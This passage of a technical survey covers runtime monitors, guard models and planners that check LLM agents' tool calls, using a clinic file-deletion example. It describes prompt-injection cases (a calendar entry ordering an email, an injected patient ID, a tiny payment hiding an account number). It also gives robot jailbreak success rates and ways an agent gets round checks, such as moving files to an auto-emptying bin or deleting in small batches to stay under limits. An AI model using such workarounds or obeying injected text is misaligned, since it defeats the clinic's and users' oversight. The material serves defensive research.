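Yao and colleagues reported that ReAct agents did better with thoughts than without them. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the content of the thoughts was responsible. A peer-reviewed version with more tests followed as Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

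A ReAct prompt contains worked examples that include thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues changed those examples and measured success in ALFWorld, the simulated household. One version had no thoughts, and another put all the thoughts before the first action. A third replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, empty advice such as taking a deep breath and working step by step.

| ALFWorld tasks solved, % | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts |
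|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success depends mostly on how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, not on the content of the thoughts or their position between actions. When both examples came from a different kind of household task, every model solved fewer than 7% of tasks.

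The claim about content is too strong for Claude 3 Opus, whose success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0% with placebo thoughts. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 60 tasks. GPT-3.5 Instruct also did worse with the placebo, although its ReAct score in the 2024 version was 44.7%, which made the placebo look almost as good.

Oddly, GPT-4's success rate fell by 43 points when thoughts were added to the examples, which suggests that the thoughts strongly influenced its actions, though for the worse. The format of the examples also changed, so the thoughts may not be the whole cause. This study tested only whether thoughts help an agent succeed, not whether they control what it does, because it varied the example thoughts in the prompt and never replaced a thought that the agent had just written.

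In ALFWorld, about 40% of the actions that GPT-3.5 Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid, meaning the game couldn't carry them out, and 80% were invalid for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An agent like that could accept a corrected thought and still fail to turn it into a working tool call. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably much better at this. Even so, a deployer running an edit test should count invalid actions separately from ignored edits.

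### Can an unfaithful thought still steer?

A defender of thought correction can reply that faithfulness doesn't matter, because the agent reads the corrected thought as new text and may follow it even if its original thought was a made-up justification. The experiments with edited text support this. Models often followed words they hadn't written, sometimes even when replacing the underlying activations had no effect.

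The reply is right about steering but leaves out detection. The corrector must recognise a problem to fix it, and its main evidence is the unfaithful thought. If the clinic's agent hurries because of the note about the full drive but writes a calm, complete-sounding justification, the corrector may return the thought unchanged, and the agent never receives a correction it would have followed. Such misses lower the 90% in the earlier calculation. If the corrector rewrites only 40% of the thoughts that lead to unsafe actions, an effect of 65 points prevents 26% of those actions.

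Hidden reasoning also makes steering less certain. The strongest experimental support for the reply comes from studies in which researchers edited fully visible reasoning. With a closed model, the original reasoning may remain in the context and lead the agent back to its first plan.

The edit test shows whether an unfaithful thought can steer a given agent's actions, provided that the sample includes thoughts known to be unfaithful. The deployer can find these with an omission test, by keeping the cases in which a planted influence changed the action and the proxy didn't mention it. The deployer then corrects those proxies, leaving the influence in place, and compares the effect with that of correcting ordinary steps. Suppose the note about the full drive made the agent skip the hold register. If correcting the proxy makes the agent check the register, the thought can steer the action even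 though it is unfaithful. If the agent deletes the files anyway, the hidden reason has more influence on the action than the written thought does.

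## Correcting the action plan instead of the thought

If editing the proxy doesn't change what the agent does, the deployer can correct the action plan, which is the ordered list of actions that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. A plan may contain a single tool call or a whole day's work.

A deployer can usually read an agent's actions even when the provider hides its reasoning, because the deployer's own software has to run each tool call. That software can also block a call, regardless of the hidden reasoning. But a tool call contains much less information than the reasoning behind it.

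### Where to intercept an action

A deployer can intercept actions in three places. One is a tool gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that receives every call. The clinic could give the gateway the only credentials for the shared drive, so that no call could bypass it. The gateway keeps working if the clinic switches to another model. But it may receive only the call, and a request to delete 1,200 files looks the same whether it came from the clinic or an attacker. The agent's software should therefore send the gateway the instruction and the history too.

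A pre-action hook is a function that the agent's software runs just before each tool call. It already has access to the instruction and the history, but it is easier to bypass. If the agent can run its own scripts, it can delete files without calling `delete_files`, and a hook that watches only that tool won't run.

At a plan-approval step, the agent submits its whole list of actions before it starts. This lets a checker compare later steps with earlier ones. The agent may still depart from the approved plan, so the deployer also needs a gateway or hook that compares each call with that plan.

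### The repair loop

Wherever the deployer intercepts the plan, the procedure is much the same:

```
failures = 0
plan = agent.propose(instruction, history)
while plan has steps left:
    problems = check_each_action(plan, instruction, history)
             + check_sequence(plan, instruction, history)
    if problems:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures == 3: stop and ask a person
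        plan = repair(plan, problems)
    else:
        step = take the first step from plan
        observation = run(step)
        add (step, observation) to history
        if observation contradicts the plan:
            plan = agent.propose(instruction, history)
```

In the clinic, the agent has listed the old files and now proposes to call `delete_files(all 1,200)` and then report that it has finished. Both actions fit the instruction. The sequence fails, because the clinic has a rule that a legal-hold lookup must come before any deletion. The software runs nothing and returns this message:

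> The `delete_files` call was not run, and all 1,200 files are still on the drive. The clinic must keep records under a legal hold, whatever their age, and this plan does not check for holds. Send a new plan that calls `list_legal_holds` before any deletion, keeps the files on hold and lists them in the report. If you cannot read the list of holds, stop and say so.

The message describes the drive's state so that the agent doesn't assume the deletion went through. It also gives the agent a way to stop if it can't carry out the request.

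Suppose the agent adds the lookup but leaves the deletion as it was. A second check that looked only for the missing lookup would pass this plan, and the agent would delete the 40 files on hold. The second check therefore has to apply every rule again:

| Check | Original plan | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up holds before deleting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out files on hold when deleting | No | No, still all 1,200 | Yes |
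| Lists files on hold in the report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Return to agent | Return to agent | Run |

In the second revision, the deletion reads `delete_files(old files not on hold)`. The agent can't name those files yet because the lookup hasn't run. Once the lookup returns the 40 files on hold, the software fills in the other 1,160 and checks the completed call before running it.

The loop needs a limit because each retry gives the checker another chance to miss something. Suppose the checker misses 10% of unsafe plans and the agent keeps proposing unsafe ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that an unsafe plan gets through within $n$ attempts is

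$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten.

### Editing, explaining or starting again

The `repair` step in the loop can take three forms, and each can break the task in its own way.

Editing the arguments directly is the most certain method. The clinic's software could look up the holds itself and remove the 40 files from the call, without the agent's cooperation. This works only if the software knows the right values. It also leaves the agent with a false account of what happened, so the agent will tell the clinic that it deleted all 1,200 files and may then remove the folder they were in. The software can prevent this by returning an accurate result, such as "1,160 deleted, 40 kept because of legal holds". Putting the correction in the result also leaves the agent's original call unchanged in the record, which avoids the providers' restrictions on editing earlier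 messages.

Written feedback suits cases where the checker can recognise a problem but doesn't know the solution. However, the agent may ignore the feedback, give up on a task it could have finished, or find a way around the objection. For example, if the checker rejects a permanent deletion, the agent might move the files to a recycle bin that empties automatically every night.

A new plan makes sense when a mistake near the beginning affects everything after it. If the agent searched the wrong drive for files to delete, correcting one deletion won't fix the rest. But a new plan can discard good steps or repeat finished ones, which matters if one of them was a payment or an email. The request for a new plan should therefore list the steps the agent has already completed.

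### What an explanation adds to a refusal

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on written feedback. The researchers trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to check every tool call before it runs. The guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis. It then judges whether the request is malicious and whether an outside attack caused the call, and rates the call's harm as 0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial) or 1 (clearly unsafe).

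Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each wrong judgement subtracted one third. A version trained only on the harm rating did worse and raised more false alarms.

They then compared two ways of using the guard. LlamaFirewall, an existing system, ends the run when the guard detects a problem. Their own method, TS-Flow, gives the agent the guard's analysis and lets it choose again. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test.

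| AgentDojo, % | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | GPT-4o: user tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5-14B: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2 | 26.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| TS-Guard, ending the run | 1.0 | 20.8 | 1.1 | 36.5 |
| TS-Guard, giving feedback | 1.2 | 42.8 | 1.8 | 42.7 |
| ShieldAgent-THU, giving feedback | 1.4 | 24.9 | 0.9 | 26.4 |

With the same guard, giving the agent feedback was almost as safe as ending the run, and the GPT-4o agent completed twice as many tasks with feedback. The difference may not be due to feedback alone, because LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's input with a separate model, which may have ended some runs.

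The bottom row shows how much the results of feedback depend on the guard. ShieldAgent-THU comes from the team that built Agent-SafetyBench and is unrelated to the rule-checking system called ShieldAgent. The accuracy and recall reported by Mou and colleagues imply that ShieldAgent-THU flagged 54% of the safe calls in their AgentDojo records, compared with 7% for TS-Guard. An agent finishes less of its work when a guard keeps objecting to safe actions, however the objections are worded.

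The content of the feedback also matters. On another test of injected instructions, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 86.5% of the time with no defence, 26.0% when the agent received only the harm rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. The full analysis also raised task completion from 52.3% to 58.1%, while the rating alone barely changed it.

The rise in completed tasks occurred because feedback helps an agent return to its task after an attacker distracts it. In one AgentDojo case, a user asked how many appointments they had on a certain day, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to email a stranger. The undefended agent sent the email, said so, and never answered the question. The clinic's agent has no attacker distracting it, so the clinic shouldn't expect the guard to help it finish more tasks.

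TS-Guard's training also focused on malicious requests and injected instructions. The clinic gave its instruction in good faith and nobody has tampered with the files, so the correct answer to each of the guard's first two questions is no. Only the harm rating could stop the deletion, and these experiments don't measure how well it detects an honest oversight.

A deployer must also decide which ratings are high enough to hold a call. TS-Guard catches 89% of the unsafe calls in the AgentDojo records if calls rated 0.5 or 1 are held, but only 53% if the deployer holds just those rated 1.

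An example that Mou and colleagues present as a success shows why the second check should examine a tool call's arguments. A user asks an agent to update a treatment plan for a patient with a chronic illness. A tool result then contains an attacker's instruction to share the cancer diagnosis of another patient, Sarah Williams. TS-Guard flags the agent's attempt to share it, and the feedback ends, "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls." The agent switches to a harmless-looking prescription tool, but the new call still uses Sarah Williams's patient ID, copied from the attacker's text. TS-Guard checks every call, yet this one runs. A check on where each argument came from would have caught the copied ID.

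Each TS-Guard check took 1.36 seconds on the researchers' hardware. The feedback lengthened the agent's input by 36% with GPT-4o and 89% with Qwen. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback into account, and that training the guard and the agent separately may leave them poorly matched. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) avoids this mismatch by training the agent to plan, check its plan, and then act or refuse. Only deployers who can train the agent's model can use this approach.

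### A critic that uses past examples

*Athena* (Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024), an older system, also gives feedback at each step. GPT-4 Turbo acts as a critic that comments on the safety of the agent's thought and action before the action runs. The agent can then choose something safer. If it still chooses the unsafe action, the critic ends the run.

Athena also puts two past cases into the agent's prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The software picks cases with instructions similar to the current one and includes an explanation of why each was safe or unsafe. Sadhu and colleagues call this verbal contrastive learning, though the model's weights don't change. In the clinic, the pair might be two earlier clean-ups, one where the agent checked the hold register and one where it deleted everything at once.

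They tested the critic and the examples separately and together in simulated environments:

| % | Safe, no critic | Safe, with critic | Helpful, no critic | Helpful, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 58 | 65 | 58 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, random pair | 50 | 79 | 62 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, similar pair | 68 | 86 | 65 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | 79 | 93 | 48 | 17 |
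| Gemini 1.5 Pro, similar pair | 86 | 93 | 51 | 28 |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 46 | 75 | 52 | 28 |
| Llama-3-70B, similar pair | 67 | 80 | 56 | 34 |

The critic made agents safer but less helpful in every setting. Similar examples without the critic raised both safety and helpfulness for all four models that Sadhu and colleagues tested, though only slightly for Mistral-7B, the one not in the table. The examples improved safety less than the critic did for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. They need no extra model call at each step, so they can be added to any of the repairs above with little extra computation.

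With only 30 test cases, one different result changes a rate by about 3 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo was both the critic and the judge, so the critic may simply have steered agents towards what the same model rates as safe. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on safety about as well as they agreed with one another, but they agreed with it much less on helpfulness.

The loss of helpfulness may depend on the agent's model. When Jiang and colleagues ran Athena on ToolEmu with newer models, helpfulness rose from 24.3% to 38.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 37.5% to 22.2% for Qwen3-235B. They also point out that a commercial critic raises privacy concerns. The clinic would have to send its agent's actions, which might include patients' names, to an outside company.

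### Turning written rules into checks

TS-Guard and Athena's critic rely on a model's judgement of what is safe. A clinic with written rules may prefer a program that applies them.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write such a program. GuardAgent takes in the rules, a description of the agent, the user's input and a log of what the agent proposes. It finds similar past cases, drafts a plan for the check and turns the plan into code, using ready-made functions where possible. The code outputs a decision to admit or deny the action, with reasons for a denial.

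The clinic's rule could become a few lines:

```
held = set(list_legal_holds(drive="shared"))
blocked = held & set(call.arguments["files"])
if blocked: deny, and return the names in blocked
```

One of GuardAgent's two tests comes close to this example. It has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, each from a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and each role may read only certain databases. With GPT-4, GuardAgent decided correctly in 98.7% of cases. GPT-4 with the same rules but no generated code was correct in 97.5%, so code added little to the decision itself, but it helped much more with the explanation. In cases that should be denied, GuardAgent identified every forbidden item 97.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% without code. An agent needs that list to know which part of its plan to fix.

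Xiang and colleagues describe one case in which the guard that didn't use code added the diagnosis database to a nurse's permissions, apparently because the nurse's question required it. A program that looks up permissions in a table wouldn't add one for that reason.

They also tried putting the rules in the agent's own prompt. With GPT-4, the agent then correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted medical questions, although it had answered all of them correctly before. The second test applies six rules to web tasks, such as requiring a driving licence to rent a car. With Llama-3.1-70B, the precision and recall they report for this test imply that GuardAgent denied 14 of the 100 permitted tasks, which contradicts their claim that it never harms the agent's work.

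*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is meant for organisations with far more rules. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and rewrite them in a formal logic that can express order, such as "a lookup must come before a deletion". It merges duplicates and groups the rules by the type of action they govern, so a deletion triggers only the rules about deletion. To check an action, it searches the history for the relevant facts and runs code to find which rules the action would break.

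Some extracted rules will be wrong or trivial, so ShieldAgent gives each rule $r$ a learned weight $\theta_r$. It compares taking the action ($a = 1$) with not taking it ($a = 0$):

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r \text{ satisfied}} \theta_r\Big), \qquad \text{allow if } P(a=1) - P(a=0) \geq \epsilon$$

The deployer chooses $\epsilon$, and a higher value makes the system stricter. Suppose the only relevant rule requires a hold lookup and has a weight of 3. Deleting files without a lookup breaks the rule and doing nothing satisfies it, so the two probabilities are about 5% and 95%. The difference is −0.90, and the action fails unless $\epsilon$ is set extremely low. After a lookup, both options satisfy the rule, so the difference is 0.

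On a test that Chen and colleagues built from attacks on web agents, ShieldAgent judged about 91% of cases correctly, compared with 83% for GuardAgent. Their abstract reports an 11.3% improvement, which matches the relative gain over a weaker method that checks every rule in turn. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per case, about half as long as GuardAgent. That delay is acceptable before deleting 1,200 files but too long to repeat before every click.

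In its tests, GuardAgent only allows or blocks actions, whereas Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent send feedback to a working agent. With this feedback, the share of completed tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and from 46.8% to 65.3% in a shopping environment. Agents still broke rules in a large share of the tasks they finished. The figures leave out unfinished tasks, so they don't show whether the feedback made agents give up more often.

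Jiang and colleagues object that rule-based guards are brittle in unfamiliar situations and often end the task. The first objection applies to any clinic whose rules never mention legal holds. The second depends on how a deployer uses the check, since the deployer can send the list of violations back to the agent as feedback instead of ending the task.

### What the plan leaves out

A plan often doesn't reveal its purpose. In one of Mou and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much they spent on a New Year's gift, and the agent prepares a payment of 0.01. A rule that blocks large transfers would let this payment through, but it is harmful because an attacker has told the agent to put another person's account number in the reference line.

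The guard in this example could read the agent's thought, in which the agent explained that it was following an instruction it had found in a transaction. Athena's critic also reads the agent's thoughts, and the logs that GuardAgent checks contain the agent's reasoning, so the results for these systems may overstate how well they would protect an agent whose reasoning is hidden. A deployer can measure the difference by running the guard on a set of labelled logs with and without the agent's thoughts.

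A plan leaves out any facts the agent overlooked. The clinic's original plan doesn't mention legal holds, so a checker that compares the plan only with the instruction, such as InferAct, would approve it. A checker needs a rule about holds or access to the register to notice the omission.

Some harm results only from a combination of steps. Suppose the agent copies patients' letters into a temporary folder and later creates a public link to that folder so a printing company can collect some leaflets. Copying letters within the drive is harmless, and so is sharing a folder of leaflets, but together the two steps publish the letters. An agent could also stay under a limit of 100 deletions per call by deleting 50 files at a time.

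### Checking one step or the whole plan

A guard that checks one step at a time can catch the public link if it has the history and connects the link with the earlier copying. TS-Guard receives the history, but its prompt includes three instructions to judge only the current action. By the time this kind of guard reaches the dangerous step, the agent may already have done something irreversible. A checker with the whole plan could flag the problem before the agent copied the first letter.

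Step checks also give false alarms more chances to interrupt a safe task. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step task is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Ending the run at every alarm stops two-fifths of the agent's safe ten-step tasks, but sending feedback instead allows most of them to continue.

A plan approved as a whole can become outdated before the agent finishes carrying it out. The clinic's agent might look up holds at 9 a.m. and start deleting files at 2 p.m. If a lawyer places a hold on three more files at noon, the agent will still delete them if it follows the approved plan. The agent may also discover that an assumption in the plan is wrong, for example if the hold register returns an error or lists files by patient instead of by name.

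The deployer can therefore check the whole plan at the start and check each irreversible step again just before it runs, using fresh information. Recording which facts each approval relied on helps. Approval of the deletion relies on the list of holds, so the clinic's software should check that list again immediately before deleting. If the list has changed, the old approval no longer counts and the remaining plan goes back to the start of the loop.

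Some harmful sequences will still get past both checks. *StepGuard* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter guard model, can check an action before it runs, or audit a finished trajectory and flag the step it classifies as unsafe. An audit happens too late to save files the agent has already deleted, but the clinic can use it to find the step that needs a new rule.

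## Routing the agent through a structured planner

A tool gateway checks whatever the agent sends it. A deployer can also limit in advance what the agent can send. The agent can reason in private at any length, but it has no tools of its own and can act only by submitting a plan in a fixed format to a structured planner, a separate component that checks the plan against stated rules and runs the steps that pass. Hidden reasoning still determines which plan the agent submits, but the agent can reach the clinic's files only through the planner.

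### What the agent submits and what comes back

The clinic's planner might have this entry for deleting a file:

```yaml
action: delete_file
arguments:
  file: file_id
preconditions:
  - age_days(file) > 730
  - hold_status(file) == "clear"
effects:
  - on_drive(file) becomes false
always:
  - every file on hold stays on the drive
agent_must_state:
  - reason
on_failure_return:
  - rule, facts, files, allowed_next
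```

The action is typed, meaning each argument must be of a stated kind. `delete_file` takes the identifier of one file, so the agent can't pass it a folder or a script. The agent can't take an action that has no entry.

A precondition is a fact that must be true before the action runs, and an effect is a fact that the action changes. The planner can use the effects to work out what will be true later in a plan that hasn't started. Suppose the clinic also required an archive copy before each deletion. A plan that copied a file and then deleted the original would pass, because copying the file makes the deletion's precondition true. The same steps in reverse order would fail.

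The rule under `always` is an invariant, meaning it must hold whatever the agent does. It also covers actions that the clinic adds later. For example, it would cover an `overwrite_file` action, as long as whoever wrote the entry listed the loss of the old version among its effects.

The agent gives its reason before each action, as it would with a required thought field. The planner doesn't evaluate this text, which is for a person or a corrector to read. If a step fails, the planner returns the broken rule, the facts that broke it, and the actions still available, so that the agent can repair the plan.

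### The clinic's rule in logic

The clinic may delete a file only if it is more than 730 days old and not under a legal hold. In symbols:

$$\forall f: \ \text{Delete}(f) \rightarrow \big(\text{age}(f) > 730 \ \land \ \neg\,\text{Held}(f)\big)$$

The agent may delete a file $f$ only if $f$ is old enough and nobody has placed it on hold. The implication goes only one way, so the rule never requires the agent to delete anything.

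The agent now submits 1,200 deletions, each with the reason "older than two years". For each one, the planner reads the file's age from the drive and its status from the hold register:

| Files | Older than 730 days | Under hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,160 | Yes | No | Delete |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Reject |

It deletes the 1,160 and returns a message about the rest:

```json
{
  "deleted": 1160,
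  "rejected": 40,
  "rule": "Every file on hold stays on the drive",
  "facts": "Hold register, read at 14:02",
  "files": ["F-0412", "F-0413", "..."],
  "allowed_next": ["report_held_files", "ask_records_manager"]
}
```

The planner enforces legal holds even if the agent never considers them or rejects advice about them. Running part of the plan is safe here because the deletions are independent. If a later step required all 1,200 files to be deleted, its precondition would fail and the planner would reject that step too.

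### Letting a search program write the plan

In the clinic example, the agent writes the plan and the planner checks it. A classical planner, a kind of search program much older than language models, can write the plan itself. It needs a problem with five parts:

$$P = \langle S, \ s_{\text{init}}, \ S_G, \ A, \ f \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $s_{\text{init}}$ is the starting state, $S_G$ is the set of states that meet the goal, $A$ is the set of actions, and $f$ is the function that gives the next state after an action. A solution is a list of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state is in $S_G$.

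Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used GPT-4 to translate requests into this form. An expert first writes a domain file in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, listing the actions with their preconditions and effects. The same file then serves for every task in that setting. For each task, the system takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the request in English, along with one worked example, and writes a problem file containing the objects, the starting state and the goal.
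2. A classical planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan, with a limit of 200 seconds.
3. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

The language model never chooses an action. Whatever it reasons in private can affect the plan only through the problem file.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains from planning competitions. The table counts every correct plan, including those longer than necessary:

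| Correct plans, % | GPT-4 alone, with an example plan | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Rearranging blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's own plans mostly failed because they included actions whose preconditions weren't met. In one blocks problem, its plan put block 3 on block 5 and, two steps later, tried to put block 2 on block 5 as well. The planner can't make that mistake, because the domain file requires the top of a block to be clear before another block is placed on it.

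These results are weak evidence of how well current models plan. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) claimed that better prompting let language models beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. But the safety argument doesn't depend on the model planning badly, because a planner whose search is sound can't return a plan that breaks a precondition in the domain file, whether the model that described the problem was careless or very capable.

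The weak point of this design is the problem description that the language model writes. Most of LLM+P's failures came from problem files that left out a fact about the starting state, such as which floor tiles were connected. The planner then found no solution, which made the error obvious. A missing legal hold would instead make more plans possible. Standard PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so the planner would treat a held file as free of holds and delete it without an error. Liu and colleagues didn't test safety rules. A clinic that adopted their design should let the language model supply the goal but load the holds directly from the register.

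### Enforcing rules about order and time

Some rules concern sequences, for which engineers often use linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its operators include $\mathbf{G}$ ("at every moment"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some later moment") and $\mathbf{W}$ (roughly "not before"). Two further rules for the clinic might be:

$$\neg\,\text{delete} \ \mathbf{W} \ \text{register\_read} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\big(\text{held}(f) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{reported}(f)\big)$$

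The left-hand rule forbids the agent from deleting anything until it has read the hold register. The right-hand rule requires a report on every held file before the task ends.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a robot monitor on such rules. A person states the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the translation. Software then turns the formulas into an automaton, a map of situations with arrows showing which events lead from one to another. In the clinic, "register not read" would be one situation. From there, reading the register leads safely to another situation, but a deletion leads to a violation.

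Before each action, the monitor follows the automaton's arrows to check whether the action leads to a violation. If it does, the monitor blocks the action, and a language model explains the problem to the agent, which then chooses again. The language model has no part in the decision to block. The monitor can also keep an agent from stopping early. In one example, a robot shelved a book and tried to finish, but its rules still required it to visit the television and put some mail on a table.

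Yang and colleagues tested 20 household tasks in a simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered handling objects.

| % | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: rules obeyed | Objects: task completed | Objects: rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| GPT-4, rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
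| Monitor, translation not checked | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Monitor, translation checked by an expert | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The 100% score for obeying rules is close to inevitable, because the experiment scored agents against the same formulas that the monitor enforced. The more informative result is that agents with the checked monitor still completed 98% of their tasks. On a real robot with more than five rules, the monitored agent always obeyed them all, while an agent with the rules in its prompt never did. Yang and colleagues assumed for this result that the formulas were correct and that there were no mechanical failures.

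An expert can't check new formulas every time a robot enters a room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write them as the robot works. The model receives general rules such as "do not harm humans", the robot's functions and a map of its surroundings. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a malicious user can't influence the rules it writes. If a person appears on the map, the model adds a rule against driving into that person. A program then compares the robot's plan with an automaton made from all the rules. If the plan passes, the robot follows it as written; otherwise, the program replaces it with the safety specification.

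The tests used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three simulated environments. An automated attack that rewords requests to get past a model's safety training succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot completed all the safe tasks either way. None of those tasks needed a partial rejection like the clinic's, so the tests didn't measure how much useful work the robot loses when only part of a plan is unsafe.

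Ravichandran and colleagues also varied how much of RoboGuard's workings the attacker could see. The attack succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker saw only inputs and outputs, 3.8% when it could read the generated rules, and 5.2% when it could also read the map. Informative error messages carry the same risk because they reveal the rules to whoever is steering the agent, but the increase in this test was small.

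Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a simpler format for people who don't want to write temporal logic. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @keep_held_files
trigger delete_file
check is_on_hold
enforce stop
end
```

The response can be `stop`, or it can be to ask the user, run a different action, or have the agent reconsider. Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's hazards, so a rate near zero is expected.

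Their test on a code-writing agent gives a better idea of false alarms. The rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers reviewed these by hand and let 58, about one in six, run as harmless.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. One language model turns the user's request into a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A second model, without access to tools, reads emails, files and web pages. Its output can fill in values in the program but can't add steps.

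CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks this before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which permits or forbids whole channels. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow email but block any message containing data that shouldn't go to its recipient. This sort of check could have caught the copied patient ID in Mou and colleagues' example.

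All this works without access to the model's reasoning. But CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which is easy for developers to write but harder to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python lets a variable change type, an error redirect the program, and a program inspect itself as it runs. Each of these makes it harder to prove beforehand where data will end up. A stricter language could rule out forbidden data flows before the program starts.

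The separation alone wouldn't save the clinic's 40 files. The instruction came from the clinic and the list came from its drive, so a program that deletes everything on the list contains no untrusted data. The clinic would also need a policy that `delete_file` accepts only identifiers that have already passed through the hold register.

### Three checks for a household robot

Formal rules work well for dates and registers, but it's hard to write one for every kitchen hazard. *SafeMind* (2025) describes an agent that keeps the staged structure of a planner but uses language models to do the checking. A planner model writes a general plan from an instruction and a photograph, and an executor model turns it into actions using a fixed list of verbs such as "open", "pour" and "wait". The safety rules are sentences in a knowledge base, each giving a cause and a consequence, such as keeping electronics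 away from water because water can short-circuit them.

Three checks surround these two models:

| Check | Position | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Task check | Before planning | Finds rules relevant to the instruction and gives them to the planner |
| Plan check | After the first plan | Pairs each step with each thing in the scene, finds more rules, and has the planner revise |
| Action check | After the executor lists its actions | Looks for violations and sends the work back to the planner or the executor |

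*SafeMind* distinguishes a robot's reasoning chain, which runs from the instruction to a list of actions, from its action chain, which controls its motors. All three checks apply to the reasoning chain, so a robot could still carry out an approved action like "put down the knife" with a dangerous movement. The checks also cannot be applied to robot models that go straight from images to movement without writing a plan.

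The researchers ran the agent on GPT-4o and tested it with about 5,000 pairs of instructions and images. The table shows how often agents avoided breaking a safety rule as the researchers added each check, with ReAct for comparison.

| Safe, % | Dangerous instruction | Dangerous surroundings | Steps that need reordering | Safety requirement in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.8 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 82.0 |
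| Planner and executor only | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| With task check | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| With task and plan checks | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| With all three | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

The full agent was safe in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for ReAct, and completed more tasks (93.8% versus 87.1%). The action check mattered most for requirements stated in the instruction, many of which concern timing, such as pouring oil within two steps of turning on the stove. Language models often miscount steps, so a final check of the actual list catches errors that the plan doesn't show. The agent still met only 84% of timing requirements, compared with 98% of ordering requirements, and a program that counts steps would do better on timing.

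The robot never carries out its list in these tests, and a GPT-4 judge decides whether the list is safe. The knowledge base also came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, which probably improved the results.

The agent still failed on 42% of the dangerous instructions. The prompt for the task check may contribute to this. It includes an example in which a rule about unattended cooking is "directly related" to the task, but the sample answer discards the rule because it doesn't cover the whole task. A formal planner would apply its rules every time, but it wouldn't detect the danger of a cat in a microwave unless someone had written a rule about cats or, better, all living things.

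### Where a planner lets harm through

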